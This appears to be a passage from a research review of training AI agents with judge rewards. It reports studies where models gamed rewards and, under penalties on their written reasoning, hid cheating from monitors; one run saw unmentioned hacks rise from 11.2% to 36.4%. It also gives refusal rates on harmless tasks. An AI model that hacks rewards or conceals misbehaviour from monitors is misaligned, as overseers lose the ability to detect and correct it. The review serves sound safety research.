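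The model could not have achieved these gains by fooling a judge, because there was no judge. But the test used the same kinds of constraints as the reward, so it could not detect violations of rules the constraints didn't cover. In addition, all three parts of the reward favoured the same kind of run, so the results don't isolate the effect of rewarding compliance.

On the full benchmark, some of the gain in compliance came from the model no longer repeating calls without making progress. Before training, it averaged 50.5 tool calls per task and repeatedly broke the ordering constraints. After training, it averaged 9.1 calls. On the four smaller sets, the number of calls hardly changed, so compliance must have improved mainly because the model made better calls in a better order.

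The tasks were also a favourable case for training, because breaking a rule earned the agent no extra reward, so it had nothing to gain from concealment. The experiment doesn't test what happens when an agent can earn more reward by breaking a rule, as an airline agent might if it satisfied more customers by cancelling bookings it should not cancel.

When the reward doesn't depend on following an instruction, the model may follow it less often. Xu cites experiments by Fu and colleagues (2025) in which a grader rewarded models only for correct answers to reasoning problems. A separate evaluation measured whether the models met the user's constraints. Qwen2.5-7B's math accuracy rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of its answers that met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Three other models showed the same pattern, with smaller falls in compliance. The grader never checked for these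 violations, so the models were not concealing them from it.

Including an instruction in the reward can prevent this loss, at least when a program can measure compliance exactly. In another study that Xu describes, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for every token by which its reasoning missed the requested length, so a miss of 1,000 tokens lowered the reward by 0.3 points. To measure compliance, the grader only had to count tokens. The model learned to keep to the requested length, and it answered more questions correctly than a model whose reasoning was cut off at a limit.

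### Graders that penalise written reasoning

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early experiment on penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They trained an agent on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. One version received a reward for passing the tests, and another received the same reward but also a penalty when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The researchers measured cheating separately from the monitor's flags.

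According to Xu, the monitor caught almost all of the first agent's cheating. The second agent solved tasks honestly more often but still cheated on others, and the monitor caught almost none of that cheating. The penalty therefore produced both improvement and concealment. A developer who looked only at the monitor's flags would have seen the improvement but missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

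Google later found a similar pattern in a training run that it had not designed as an experiment. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. They cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the details.

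The shortcuts were reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Over the course of training, Google measured three changes:

- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

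The last two percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's attempts, so they don't show how often the model hacked. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the solution features, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in hacking-related words would then be much larger than the drop in open hacking, which would be about 10%.

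In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, the model used roughly the same amount of hacking-related language throughout. This suggests that a grader that could read those thoughts applied the penalty, and that the penalty made the model discuss hacking less. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking features, since the reward for completing tasks alone could have caused it.

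The separate check in this case used features of the solutions as indirect evidence. It may misclassify some solutions, but it doesn't depend on whether the model mentions a hack. A judge that relied on the written reasoning would have missed more hacks as training went on, but one that examined the solutions might not have, because the evidence remained in them.

Both experiments involved shortcuts in tasks rather than violations of a rule document such as an airline's. The accidental penalty seems to have had less effect than the deliberate one, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end. But Baker and colleagues measured what a monitor caught, while Google measured what the model mentioned, so the results are not directly comparable.

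### Training on a judge's safety preferences

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained agents on a judge's verdicts and then tested them on separate benchmarks. Each agent attempted each task four times. The judge compared every pair of attempts and either chose the safer and more appropriate one or declared a tie. An attempt earned one point per win and half a point per tie. The judge read complete trajectories, including the agent's written plans and safety checks. Smaller parts of the reward encouraged the correct format and penalised long turns.

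The table shows results for three models before and after training. The first three rows come from AgentHarm, which pairs its harmful tasks with similar harmless ones. The other rows come from Agent Security Bench, in which attackers try to make the agent follow malicious instructions.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score, from 0 to 1 | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
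| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Successful attacks in the user's message | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Successful attacks in tool results | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% |
| Normal tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

Qwen2.5 became safer on every measure of harm and attack. Its harm score halved, mainly because it refused more harmful tasks. Among the tasks it did not refuse, average harm fell only from 0.58 to 0.52. Despite this caution, its success rate on standard multi-turn tasks rose from 21.0% to 28.5% on BFCL, a test that checks whether the agent leaves simulated systems in the correct final state.

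Phi-4 moved in the other direction, becoming more useful but easier to attack. It had refused many harmless tasks before training, and afterwards it refused fewer tasks, both harmless and harmful. However, its leakage rate on PrivacyLens, which tests whether agents reveal private information, fell from 38% to 32%. Training on the same kind of verdict can therefore make one agent safer and another less safe on the same measure, depending partly on how cautious each was before training.

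Training also seemed to reduce harm more when the judge compared runs than when it scored each one separately. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5, the trained agent's harm score was 0.09 with comparisons and 0.14 with separate scores. They argue that comparisons better distinguish an agent that refuses at once from one that stops only after taking several unsafe steps. But the run the judge prefers may still break a rule, so the judge needs some good runs to choose from.

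Agarwal and colleagues also found that the judge ranked runs more consistently as training went on, and they interpret this as the judge settling on a stable standard. But the judge was a prompted model that was not learning, so the runs must have changed, and they may have become easier to rank for good or bad reasons. The flight-booking judge was also very consistent, but usually wrong when it reported a violation.

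The written safety checks were a poor guide to how safely the agents acted. After training, Qwen3 almost never wrote one, yet it refused harmful tasks slightly more often and resisted more attacks. The length penalty probably helped remove the checks. Their loss could have made an agent look less safe than it was, unlike in Google's run, where a change in the written reasoning made the model look better than it was.

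These results are good evidence that a judge's verdicts can improve some agents' behaviour. They are weaker evidence about rule compliance, because the judge assessed general safety and appropriateness rather than whether the agent followed a particular rule document. The benchmarks also measure the final agent's behaviour, not how the judge's recall changed during training.

### Exploitation, concealment and improvement

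The table sorts the main training runs by what the grader read and what the separate evidence supports.

| Training run | What the grader read | Separate evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, GRPO auditor | Conversation and tool evidence | Exact check and human labels | Judge exploitation, with some real improvement |
| Strong grader described by Xu | Code and actions | Count of cheating attempts | Real improvement |
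| Elkoussy and Perez | Tool calls and answer | New tasks, but the same kinds of constraints | Real improvement |
| Baker and colleagues, with penalty | Test results and reasoning | Separate measure of cheating | Concealment and real improvement |
| Google's accidental penalty | Reasoning, and probably the solution | Features of the solutions | Concealment in the reasoning |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Actions and reasoning | Other benchmarks | Improvement for Qwen2.5, mixed results for Phi-4 |

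In both cases of concealment, the penalty depended on the model's written reasoning. This fits the idea that a model can change what it writes more easily than what it does. But the six runs used different models, tasks and rewards, so they can't establish that reading the reasoning was the cause. The judge used by Agarwal and colleagues also read the reasoning, and Qwen2.5 still improved on separate tests. That judge compared whole runs instead of penalising particular thoughts, which may be an important difference.

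None of these experiments trained an agent on a judge's verdicts about written rules and then counted its violations with an exact check. A more decisive experiment would do this with tasks in which breaking a rule makes success easier. Researchers would train several copies of the same agent, each with a different reward:

- task success only
- task success and a judge that reads messages and tool calls
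- task success and a judge that also reads the written reasoning
- task success and an exact check

They would run the exact check on every copy, but use it as a reward only for the last one. At each checkpoint, they would measure the true violation rate, the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, and how often the agent completed or refused legitimate tasks. They would also measure how many violations an agent mentions in its reasoning, if it writes its reasoning out.

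If violations fell while the judge's recall stayed the same, the agent would have improved. If recall fell while violations continued, the agent might be committing the same violations in ways that are harder to detect, or it might have switched to a kind the judge had always missed. Measuring recall separately for each kind of violation would help distinguish these two cases. Leaving a few rules out of the reward would show whether the agent had learned to follow its rule document in general or only the parts the judge checked.

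An experiment to detect a fall in the judge's recall during training would have to be large. With 100 violations at a checkpoint, a measured recall of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough to reveal a fall to 60%. Collecting 100 violations takes about 2,000 runs if the agent breaks a rule in 5% of them, and about 10,000 if training lowers the rate to 1%. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, since whether the agent finds a weakness in the judge may depend on chance.

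People would have to label the runs for rules that a program can't test, and they should see the full record, not just the agent's final answer. Xu cites experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on a model of human preferences made answers more convincing to human evaluators but no more correct, and sometimes less so.
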